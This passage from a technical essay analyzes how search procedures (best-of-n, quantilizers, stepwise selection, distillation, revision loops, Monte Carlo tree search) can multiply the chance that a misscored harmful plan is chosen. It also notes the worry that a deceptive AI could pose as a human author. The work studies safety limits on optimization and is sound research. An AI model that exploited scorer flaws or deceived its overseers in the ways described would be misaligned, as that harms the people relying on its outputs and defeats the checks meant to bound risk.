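Experiments with language models show the same advantage. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes *blockwise* selection, which draws several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. This method reached similar rewards to whole-response selection with far fewer candidates. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), the responses were 256 tokens long and the blocks 16 tokens. On 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidates per block gave a higher worst-case reward across several objectives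 than choosing the best of 16 whole responses, and it generated a quarter as many tokens. However, the ceiling on its density ratio is $4^{16}$, about 4.3 billion, compared with 16 for whole responses. The experiment measured reward, not harm, so it shows how strong the search is but not how close a real scorer's mistakes would bring harmful responses to that ceiling.

KL divergence reflects little of this difference, because it adds across steps while the ceiling on the density ratio multiplies. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most the expected number of blocks times the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For ten steps of best-of-4, this bound is 6.4 nats. The distilled model in the table has almost the same KL bound, 5.9 nats, but its largest possible density ratio is about a thousandth of the stepwise one.

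An operator could instead cap the ratio for the whole plan and divide it evenly among the steps. To keep the total at 40 over ten steps, each step could raise an action's probability by a factor of at most about 1.45. A quantilizer would then have to sample from the top 69 percent of actions at every step, which is very little selection. Even best-of-2 at every step exceeds the limit, since its ratio over ten steps can reach $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

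### Harm that builds up across choices

The multiplied ceiling is a worst case, and whether it matters depends on how the harm arises. If each step can do damage independently of the others, best-of-4 makes the expected damage of each step, and therefore the total, at most four times larger. The same holds when a company runs a system a thousand times a day on unrelated tasks. The expected number of disasters grows with the number of runs, but it would also grow under the base policy, so the ratio between the two stays at most n.

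Harm that requires a combination of choices is different, which is why Taylor warned, as MIRI reported, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In one of her examples, an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount. The base policy chooses uniformly, and the quantilizer keeps the top eighth. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. If all the harm comes from pairs in that range, the agent does 64 times as much harm as the base policy. If it quantilizes the two games as one decision, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and does only 8 times as much harm as the base policy.

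In Taylor's other example, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base policy does each half the time. Unknown to the operators, another computer records every decision as a 0 or 1, and after a million decisions it runs the resulting file as a program. A sequence of trades could then spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, although each trade is ordinary. Anyone who assumed that harm adds up over trades would conclude that the trading program was at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor expected that quantilizing each decision separately would usually be safe, and it would not produce this sequence unless the score happened to favor it. But the assumption of additive harm doesn't exclude such a sequence, and Taylor left open whether some weaker assumption would.

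The risk also depends on what the step scores measure. If each score estimates progress toward a distant goal, every choice pushes toward that goal. If a person instead judges the situation a few steps ahead, no choice aims at anything later. A chess program that chose moves this way would keep reaching positions that its user rates as good but could reach alone only by luck. It would play much better than the user, though worse than a program that tried to win. This protection would depend on the user's judgment, and strong chess programs beat people partly with moves that people misjudge.

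### Limiting a whole policy

Quantilizing a long sequence as one decision gives a better guarantee, but the number of possible sequences is enormous. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) uses a more manageable formulation based on a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential choice that specifies the states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every state. The unknown harm is a nonnegative penalty on states, with a limited average under the base policy. The *quantilal* policy has the best guaranteed result when an adversary chooses the penalty.

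Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let σ be the base policy. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state that π visits most often relative to σ. The quantilal policy therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where R is the reward and η sets the price of moving away from the base policy. The second term is again a density ratio, but it applies to the states the policy visits and not to each choice it makes. There is one ratio for the whole policy, and it doesn't automatically grow with the number of steps. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in harmful states and the largest ratio is 5, the new policy spends at most five thousandths there, however long it runs.

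An algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing a policy is not fundamentally harder than optimizing one. A quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy does, but unlike an optimal policy it generally has to choose among actions at random.

The guarantee covers only harm that depends on the states in the model. To protect against the trading file, the state would have to include every past trade, and a million trades have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible records. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states is still far too slow with that many. Even the ten-step task is difficult, because ten possible actions per step give 10 billion complete plans. Language models work with far longer histories, so for them the theorem is more useful as a description of a good limit than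 as a way to compute one.

### Distillation and training rounds

Distillation moves the cost of search from deployment to training. Let F(s) be the fraction of base-policy outputs that score at most s. The best of n outputs scores at most s with probability $F(s)^n$, so a model that imitates best-of-n perfectly has the score distribution $F^n$. Applying best-of-n to this new model and distilling again gives

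$$(F^n)^n = F^{n^2},$$

and after k rounds the distribution is $F^{n^k}$. If no two outputs tie, the outputs themselves also have exactly the same distribution as best-of-$n^k$ sampling from the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are thus equivalent to best-of-1,024, and twenty rounds to best-of-1,048,576, while each use still takes a single draw.

*BOND*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, turns this identity into a training method and tests it on a model that summarizes news articles. With a single distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward soon stopped rising, and it stopped earliest for the smallest n. With repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4, where the model being sampled was updated every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising. In later experiments with Gemma, Google's family of open models, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly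 linearly during training. This follows from the identity, because each round of best-of-2 adds about 0.69 nats while it doubles the largest possible density ratio.

The paper warns that too large an n eventually causes over-optimization, and it lists not having to choose n in advance as an advantage. For a safety argument, losing that fixed n is a drawback, because n was the limit. Google used the method on several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Someone who downloads that model and draws one answer has a search budget of one, but the answer still reflects all the selection done in training. The game-playing program AlphaZero also learned by imitating the results of its own search.

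Real distillation is only approximate, which weakens the guarantee further. A trained model may resemble best-of-1,024 on average and still make some rare output far more than 1,024 times as likely, since a small KL divergence doesn't cap any single density ratio. Testing the distilled model directly works poorly for rare disasters. In the ten-step example, distillation makes the harmful plan about a thousand times as likely, yet a test of a million plans would still have only a 10 percent chance of finding it.

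Stepwise selection and distillation can also compound each other. If developers run two rounds of stepwise best-of-4 and distillation, each step becomes equivalent to the best of 16. The probability of the harmful plan rises from 1 in 43,000 to 13 percent, even though the model drafts each step only once at deployment.

*Faster WIND* (2024) shows that repeated best-of-n distillation approaches the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred output. With a single fixed scorer and nothing holding the model near its starting point, the formula $F^{n^k}$ has the same limit, a model that always returns the top-scoring output, so a series of mild steps ends in ordinary maximization.

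Developers can slow this process by changing the scorer or the starting point between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated training in which the scorer improved from round to round, using a more reliable scorer as a stand-in for true quality. Over-optimization shrank as the scorers improved, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust option, although it left less room for optimization. This fits the arithmetic above, since a fresh start prevents one round's selection from multiplying the next.

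Developers may also train a model specifically for use with search. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) analyzes training for best-of-N use, in which each sample's influence on the model is proportional to $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is its score percentile. This is also the density ratio of best-of-N sampling. Training therefore ignores average outputs and reinforces the best ones, and the paper finds that it encourages heavy tails, in which very high scores are less rare. If the scorer has a flaw, some of those high-scoring outputs may be exploits. Best-of-10 sampling from this model still multiplies risk by at most ten, but the baseline is now the trained model's own rate of harm, which nobody has measured yet.

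### Search that learns from its own drafts

Every method discussed so far draws candidates from a base policy and then chooses among them. Many systems instead revise their drafts, or use the scores of earlier drafts to write new ones. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats selecting among samples, searching over partial solutions and refining a candidate as different procedures for minimizing the same function. The procedures do share that aim, but their risks differ greatly.

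The n-fold limit doesn't hold for these systems, because only their first draft comes from the base policy. In the database example, one first draft in a million deletes the old records before checking the new copy. Suppose the scorer marks an ordinary first draft down for being slow, and the model reads this before it tries again. If half of its second drafts then delete the records before checking, a budget of two samples has raised the chance of the dangerous plan about 500,000-fold. This factor depends on how the model responds to feedback, and the number of samples doesn't limit it.

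Revision can be dangerous even if the model never receives its scores as input. Suppose a system drafts a ten-step plan, then repeatedly picks a step at random, draws a replacement from the base policy and keeps it unless the score falls. A budget of 400 step samples covers the draft and 390 attempted edits. If the score rises with each harmful action, the system ends up with all ten harmful actions 83 percent of the time. Each replacement is an ordinary draw from the base policy, and the system can collect the harmful actions one at a time.

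Operators can recover a limit by treating the whole revision loop as the base policy. They would run the loop many times, measure how often its final output is harmful, and apply the n-fold limit when choosing among n complete runs. The measured rate would hold only for that loop at that length, so a longer loop would need new tests.

The following table gives the chance of the harmful plan when each procedure may use 400 step samples per task.

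| Search procedure | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Best of 40 whole plans from the base policy | 1 in 250 million |
| Best of 40 whole plans from the distilled model | 1 in 244,000 |
| One plan, then 390 attempted edits | 83% |
| Best of 40 at every step | 86% |

An operator who switched from the first procedure to the last would raise the risk about 200-million-fold while staying within the same cap on samples. A cap on samples limits harm only if the search procedure and the model are also specified.

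## Tree search and the fading pull of the prior policy

The n-fold limit does not cover search that uses its earlier results to decide what to try next. The best-studied search of this kind is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations from the current situation and spends more simulations on the ones that have scored well. In most modern versions, a model's own preferences among actions also steer the search, which pulls it back toward the base policy. A known formula describes how that pull weakens as the budget grows, but it is little help in predicting when a rare and dangerous action gets through. That depends mostly on a default setting that programmers choose for other reasons.

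### How the search spends its simulations

The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The probabilities are the *prior policy*, the base policy for a single move, and the estimate is the proxy score.

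Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not seen. The search adds this position to the tree, asks the network to score it, and passes the score back up, so that every move along the path updates its average. On the way down, the search always takes the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

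Here Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through move a, π(a) is the move's prior probability, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it from this position, N is the total number of tries from this position, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have scored well. The second is a bonus for moves with high prior probability that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each try.

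When its search budget runs out, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. It plays the most visited move in matches, but during training it picks at random in proportion to visits. The network is then trained to predict the visit counts, and the effects of this distillation compound from round to round.

The same network can run with very different search budgets. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. In its chess matches, it searched about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute per move, enough for almost five million positions.

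### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

The selection formula was a handmade rule, and for some years nobody could say what the visit counts were an answer to. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of a simple problem. Let |A| be the number of available actions, and count one extra visit for each, so that an action's share of the visits is

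$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1+n(a)}{|A|+N}.$$

The bonus in the selection formula then equals λ_N times π(a)/π̂(a), where

$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

So the bonus is large when an action has received a smaller share of visits than the prior policy would give it. Each new simulation goes to the action whose extra visit would most improve

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi, y],$$

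where y is the visit distribution. The first part is the estimated value of acting according to y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior policy, and λ_N is the strength of the pull. The policy that maximizes the whole expression, the *regularized policy*, has a closed form,

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

where α is the number, slightly above the best action's value, that makes the probabilities add up to one.

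So an action scoring 0.5 below the best one can keep a probability of at most λ_N/0.5, however strongly the prior policy favors it. The table gives both figures for c = 1.25, a common setting, and 30 actions, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position.

| Simulations (N) | Pull of the prior (λ_N) | Most probability an action can keep if it scores 0.5 below the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 20% |
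| 100 | 0.096 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 2.5% |

The prior's pull hardly changes between 10 and 100 simulations. It rises until the number of simulations, N, equals the number of actions, where it peaks at 0.114, and then falls, eventually in proportion to 1/√N. At that point, a hundredfold increase in budget weakens it about tenfold. With these settings, the pull of AlphaZero's prior was about 75 times weaker in a match with one minute per move than in training.

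The visit counts follow the regularized policy only loosely at first. Grill and colleagues prove that if the policy stays fixed during the search, the two differ by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) for any action after N simulations. With 30 actions, this bound is 22 percentage points at 100 simulations and 0.3 points at 10,000. But the case that matters for safety is when the search discovers something new, and then the policy changes.

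### A floor where a quantilizer has a ceiling

A penalty for leaving the base policy sounds like a soft version of a quantilizer. It behaves quite differently, because of the direction in which it measures KL divergence. AlphaZero's penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi, y] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)},$$

which weights every action by its *prior* probability. Taking probability away from a common action is expensive. Adding probability to a rare one costs almost nothing in itself, because the rare action's own term has almost no weight. The KL divergence used so far for best-of-n and distillation weights each action by its new probability, so it charges heavily for making a rare action common.

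A system has two possible actions. The safe one has a prior of 0.999 and a score of 0.5. The other is a hazard with a prior of 0.001, and the scorer wrongly rates it 1. We assume for now that the search already has both scores. The table compares the chance of choosing the hazard under a quantilizer, under AlphaZero's penalty, and under a penalty of the same strength with the ordinary KL divergence.

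| N | Quantilizer, q = 1/N | AlphaZero's penalty | Ordinary KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 76% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | nearly 100% |

At N = 10 the regularized policy makes the hazard 343 times as likely as the prior policy does, while the quantilizer allows a factor of 10. AlphaZero's penalty for that change is only 0.41 nats, whereas the ordinary KL divergence would be 1.73. The density ratio is λ_N/(α − Q(a)), and nothing limits it except that a probability can't exceed one. AlphaZero's penalty keeps the actions the prior favors from falling to zero probability, because it would become infinite if any of them did. A quantilizer instead limits how far any action's probability can rise relative to the prior, but it can reduce an action's probability to zero.

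The ordinary KL penalty is much stricter at small budgets but weakens faster as the budget grows, because the odds of the hazard grow exponentially in 1/λ_N. It is the safest of the three at 100 simulations but offers almost no protection at 1,000.

### The first visit

The prior's pull is so weak that a tree search with 100 simulations would choose the hazard three times in four if it had the hazard's score, as the table above assumed. A real search gets that score only by running a simulation on the hazard, and at this budget it has never done so. Until it does, it uses a placeholder value, and the protection depends on what that placeholder is.

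*First play urgency* is the name that *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) uses for this placeholder, and programs set it in different ways. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, starts every untried action at 0. ELF, a Go program, starts it at the best average among the moves already tried. In the two-action case, the search tries the hazard once

$$v_0 + 0.001\,c\,\sqrt{N} \;>\; 0.5 + 0.999\,c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N},$$

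where v₀ is the placeholder and all N simulations so far have gone to the safe action. If v₀ = 0 and c = 1.25, the hazard's bonus must first make up the whole gap of 0.5, which takes about 162,000 simulations. If v₀ equals the parent position's value, here 0.5, there is no gap to make up. The search tries the hazard after about 1,000 simulations, whatever the value of c.

The difference widens for rarer hazards. A program that starts unvisited moves at their parent's value first visits a hazard after about 1/p simulations, where p is the hazard's prior probability. In a program that starts them at 0, the number of simulations needed grows with the square of 1/p. For a hazard with a prior of one in a million, the first visit comes after about a million simulations in the first program and about 160 billion in the second.

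In the textbook's code, c rises slowly with the number of visits, as it does in some later DeepMind programs, and this alone lowers the threshold from 162,000 to about 44,000. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports that AlphaZero's starting value of zero for untried moves caused a lot of confusion, because zero means a loss if scores run from 0 to 1 and a draw if they run from −1 to 1. Treating untried moves as draws led to too much exploration when the program was losing, because every untried move then looked better than the moves it had already examined.

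That last case is the worst of the four in the table below. If the safe action scores only 0.3 and untried actions start at 0.5, the search tries the hazard after about 35 simulations.

| Starting value of untried actions | Score of the safe action | Simulations before the search tries the hazard | Simulations before the hazard has the most visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with c rising slowly | 0.5 | 44,000 | 89,000 |
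| 0, with c fixed at 1.25 | 0.5 | 162,000 | 324,000 |
| The parent's value (0.5) | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A draw (0.5), in a losing position | 0.3 | 35 | 70 |

The last column shows how abruptly the protection ends. In the third row, the hazard's average jumps from the placeholder of 0.5 to 1 as soon as the search tries it, and its probability under the regularized policy jumps from 0.1 percent to 92 percent. The search then sends more than 150,000 simulations in a row to the hazard before it returns to the safe action. A system that plays its most visited action never picks the hazard at 1,900 simulations and always picks it at 2,100, so a team could test it a million times at 1,000 simulations and see no failures. Best-of-n sampling gives operators more warning because its risk grows in proportion to n.

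The fourth row also exceeds the n-fold limit. After about 70 simulations, the system chooses an action that the base policy takes once in a thousand tries, so the density ratio is 1,000.

Hazards that need several rare steps are harder to find, unless the scorer gives the early steps a higher score. Suppose a harmful plan needs two rare actions in a row, each with a prior of 0.001, and that untried actions start at the parent's value. If the score stays at 0.5 until the second action, the search divides its simulations in proportion to the prior policy. It tries the second action only after about a thousand simulations have gone through the first, which takes about a million simulations in all. The base policy would also produce the plan about once in a million attempts. If the scorer instead gives the branch behind the first action 0.6, the search concentrates on that branch as soon as it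 finds it and tries the second action after about 2,000 simulations in all. An error of 0.1 in the scorer therefore reduces the number of simulations needed to find the plan by a factor of 500.

During training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the root of the tree so that it explores. If the noise raises the hazard's prior from 0.001 to 0.01, a search that starts untried actions at the parent's value tries the hazard after about 100 simulations. The noise helps AlphaZero learn chess, but it defeats the purpose of a trusted prior, which is to keep the search away from hazards.

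### Search held close to human play

In AlphaZero, the prior policy helps the search find good moves quickly. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta and several universities used the same mathematics to build game programs that play well but still play like people. Their work is the closest thing to experiments on search with a deliberate pull toward a trusted base policy.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added tree search to networks trained purely to imitate human players. For chess they used the Maia models, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar rating. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They fixed the budget at 50 simulations, varied c, which scales λ_N directly, and measured how often the program's first choice matched the move a person had played.

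| Percentage of human moves predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A little search made the programs play more like humans, presumably because people also look ahead. As the prior policy's pull weakened, the programs matched human moves less well, and at c = 0.5 they did worse than the plain imitator in all three rows. The match held up under a weaker pull for strong players than for beginners. Search also made the programs much stronger. Some versions won more than 90 percent of their 1,000 games against the imitator alone while still predicting human moves better than it did. Earlier work on the same chess models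 had found that tree search made them play much less like humans, but it had used the settings of a standard chess engine.

Since λ_N depends on both c and N, the results also suggest the effect of a larger budget. With 30 legal moves, c = 0.5 at 50 simulations gives about the same pull toward the prior as c = 1.25 at 740 simulations. The comparison is rough because extra simulations also improve the value estimates. Keeping the pull that worked best for strong chess players while going from 50 to 5,000 simulations would require raising c from 2 to about 12.6.

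Jacob and colleagues then moved to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances in early twentieth-century Europe, in the version without messages between players. Everyone moves at once, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Their algorithm, piKL, instead settles on a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where τ is the policy that imitates people. This corresponds to the ordinary KL penalty, with one important change, which is that λ is a constant that the designer picks. The pull does not fade as the search runs longer. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/λ) times likelier than under τ, whatever the budget.

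The strength of that protection depends on λ. With λ = 1 the factor is at most 2.7. With λ = 0.1 it can reach about 22,000, which gives the hazard a 13 percent chance in the two-action example. With λ = 0.001 the limit has more than 400 digits. A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, with λ from 1 to 10. Its simulated human players averaged 21.8 at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, against 19.7 for plain imitation.

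Jacob and colleagues measured how well each Diplomacy program predicted human moves in 226 games and how it scored in 700 games against six copies of the imitator. Search with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as high. Search with λ = 0.001 scored about 5 percent higher than search with no pull toward the imitator and predicted human moves about 6 percent more accurately. Two programs trained by playing against themselves predicted only 29 and 38 percent of human orders.

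Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also applied the idea to training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their program, Diplodocus, learned from games among simulated players with different values of λ, all tied to the same imitation policy. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, who knew that each game included one program but not which player it was. Among those who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third on Elo, a standard rating of playing strength. DORA, which had trained by self-play with no human data, ranked 32nd of 43. The two versions had average scores of 26 and 27 percent, with margins of error of about 4 percentage points, so the result does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

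The prior policy had little effect on Diplodocus's final choice of move. After the opening turn it played with λ = 0.0001, at which a difference of 0.001 in estimated score makes one action about 22,000 times likelier relative to another. Its human style had to come mostly from the values it had learned among humanlike players and from a shortlist of at most 30 likely actions per player each turn. A shortlist is a cruder limit than a KL penalty, but it completely rules out any action that isn't on it.

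### Small budgets and faster searches

In games, the delay between finding a high-scoring action and choosing it is a drawback, and Grill and colleagues set out to remove it. They observed that a promising discovery may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it, that a few visits can represent only coarse probabilities, and that the search tries some actions only when the budget is large. They therefore computed the regularized policy exactly and used it for searching, acting and training.

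They tested the change on a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the changed version did much better than the original at 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable from about 24. On a simulated running robot with 30 possible actions, the changed version was ahead at 4 simulations. At 50, both reached the same final level, but the changed version got there sooner. The results are averages over 8 training runs for Ms. Pac-Man and 3 for the robot, so the small differences at high budgets are less certain than the large ones at low budgets.

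The improvement at low budgets makes the search less safe, because it comes from removing some of the inertia that makes a small budget protective. In the two-action case with untried actions starting at the parent's value, an ordinary search that has just found the hazard at 1,000 simulations still has 99.9 percent of its visits on the safe action. A search that acts on the exact regularized policy would choose the hazard 92 percent of the time.

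The exact policy does not always perform better than AlphaZero's rule. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), which used tree search to find formal mathematical proofs, got better results with the exact policy on one set of problems and with AlphaZero's rule on two others. But the exact policy has become a common starting point for new search methods. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, reversed the argument to derive new selection rules whose bonus also depends on how much an action's scores have varied. With 64 simulations per move on a set of simplified Atari games, the new rules matched or beat the old ones.

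Under Weichart's rules, a small change can also greatly shift when the search first tries the hazard. If a program sets the variation of untried actions to zero and starts their values at 0, the hazard's bonus grows only with the logarithm of N, so the search would need about 10^72 simulations to try it. If untried actions start at the parent's value instead, the search again needs about 1,000.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, allocate simulations independently of the scores. They divide the simulations at each position among the actions in advance, in proportion to the prior policy, and then compute the regularized policy from the bottom of the tree up. They did this for speed, since a graphics processor can then score many positions at once. On a single Othello position, the standard method took 13 milliseconds to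 run 32 simulations, while the new method took 14 milliseconds to run 2,048.

The new method was slightly weaker at equal budgets, losing by an average of 4 discs in 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time per game. A limit on thinking time is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on simulations, because better software alone can multiply the number of simulations that fit in the same time.

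The method can choose an action only if that action received a simulation, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's prior probability. For a single move, this restores the n-fold limit that ordinary tree search lacks, a side effect that the method's designers do not discuss. With 100 simulations, the search tries the hazard 10 percent of the time and gives it a probability of about 75 percent when it does, for an overall risk of about 7.5 percent. Best-of-100 sampling would return it 9.5 percent of the time. The limit still multiplies over a sequence of moves. It would also disappear under the change that Frankston and Howard plan to test next, in which the search explores the same position several times and uses the results of each round to guide the next.

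*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to speed up the search. The program runs many simulations in parallel, each drawn at random from a regularized policy. It flattens that policy so that the simulations do not all go to the same place, which also makes rare actions more likely. If it takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, for example, a hazard with a probability of 0.1 percent gets about 3 percent of the simulations. The program reweights the scores afterward to keep its averages correct, but by then it has found the hazard. The method improved with more parallel compute in chess, Go and several other tasks, including box-pushing puzzles solved by a language model, so larger tree searches are becoming practical outside board games.

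### Why games flatter search

In chess the score is the true goal. Silver and colleagues scored finished games by the rules, as a win, a draw or a loss, so a winning move cannot be bad for the player. The network's estimates in the middle of a game can be wrong, but a deeper search tends to correct them because it gets closer to positions where the rules determine the result. AlphaZero therefore kept getting stronger with more thinking time. When a scorer overrates deleting old customer records, there is no final position where the rules would correct the error, so a deeper search only favors deletion more strongly.

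Tree search is somewhat resistant to errors in its scorer. Silver and colleagues point out that it averages the scores of all the positions in a branch, so isolated errors tend to cancel, whereas traditional chess programs carry the largest error up to the root. Averaging helps only when the errors are unrelated. Oren and colleagues note that a network returns the same score each time it evaluates the same position, so repeated evaluation does not reduce the error, and that a policy can improve according to the search's own values without actually improving. If a scorer overrates every plan that skips a safety check, all the positions in that branch share the same error, and averaging does not remove it.

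Diplomacy comes closer to a case where the score stops tracking the goal. DORA learned its values from games against copies of itself, and they suited those games. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it did very well among its own copies but poorly among humanlike players, whose conventions it had never learned. Keeping its play closer to human play fixed much of this. But drifting from the base policy only lost points, spread over many ordinary moves, and the games contained no rare action that could do lasting damage.

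Jacob and colleagues would also have missed such an action, because they measured how often a program's first choice matched a person's, which reveals almost nothing about moves that people make once in a thousand games.

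## Objections to trusting closeness to the base policy

A cap on search limits the rate of harm to some multiple of the base policy's rate. Critics have questioned both that rate and the multiple, and some doubt that a system held so close to its base policy is worth building. Even when a system draws only one sample, some of their objections defeat the claim that weak search is safe, while others matter only at large budgets. Several are much stronger against a KL penalty than against a cap on samples, so it matters which one an operator relies on.

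### The base policy may not be safe

The n-fold limit is useful only if the base policy rarely does harm. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests getting such a policy by training a model on human text and prompting it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model then writes as some author who fits the prompt, and a few such authors are dangerous. One might be a bad person who sincerely claims to be good. Another might be a well-meaning biologist whose invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

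A larger search budget makes it more likely that the top-scoring draft comes from an unusual simulated author. Jermyn argues that the best of many samples may be the work of a biologist more capable than anyone now alive, or of a living biologist on the best day of their career. It may also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist, and Jermyn knew of no way to prevent this. A small budget does not rule this out. If such an author produces 1 in 100 drafts and always gets the top score, best-of-16 sampling returns its work 15 percent of the time.

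A prompt can also raise the probability of an output as much as drawing many samples, without using any of the search budget. Jermyn considers asking for an "extremely capable" person, which restricts the model to a subset of the authors it can imitate. If one author in 1,000 fits that description and the model conditions on it correctly, anything those authors write can become up to 1,000 times likelier, the same limit as for best-of-1,000 sampling. Operators therefore have to measure the rate of harm with the prompt they will use.

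A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other optimizers when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, not to make generative models safer. This answers the complaint that a quantilizer is riskier than its base model, but someone still has to supply a safe base model. The same commenter worried more about an unsafe training distribution than about the statistics of filtering, and *Embedded Agency* lists where trusted distributions would come from as an open problem.

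Another commenter proposed that the model keep training on its own better outputs, so that its standard for good biology research slowly rises. Jermyn still worried that a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. Repeated distillation supports this concern, because the effects of selection multiply from round to round.

If the base policy is unsafe, staying close to it doesn't ensure safety at any search budget, even a single sample. If the danger comes only from very rare authors whom the policy imitates, this objection matters little until the budget approaches the inverse of their frequency.

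### Heavy tails

Another worry is that some harms are too large for an average to describe. A commenter on Jermyn's post wrote that the guarantee needs a ceiling on the gap between each action's proxy score and its true value, and Jermyn doubted that anyone could supply a useful one. The n-fold limit only requires the average gap to be finite, so the gap for a single action can be arbitrarily large.

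For example, let harm exceed x units with probability $x^{-1.5}$ for every x above 1. Harms of any size can occur, but the average is 3 units. If the scorer always picks the most harmful draft, best-of-10 sampling does 12.6 units of harm on average, about 4 times as much as the base policy. Best-of-10,000 does about 414 times as much. Both are well below the ceilings of 10 and 10,000 times.

An infinite average would make the limit on expected harm empty at every budget, even with no search at all.

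Heavy tails also make the average harm hard to estimate in practice. A disaster that causes 10 million units of harm and occurs once in a million outputs adds 10 units to the average harm per output. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines heavy-tailed errors in the scorer, mainly to challenge the KL penalty that developers use to keep a model near its base policy during training. It proves that when proxy scores under the base policy have a heavy tail, for any average score there is a policy that achieves it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

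The table shows this for errors that exceed t with probability $t^{-3}$. In each row, the new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise only rescales the distribution.

| Size of error (t) | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 nats | 100,000 |
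| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 10 trillion |

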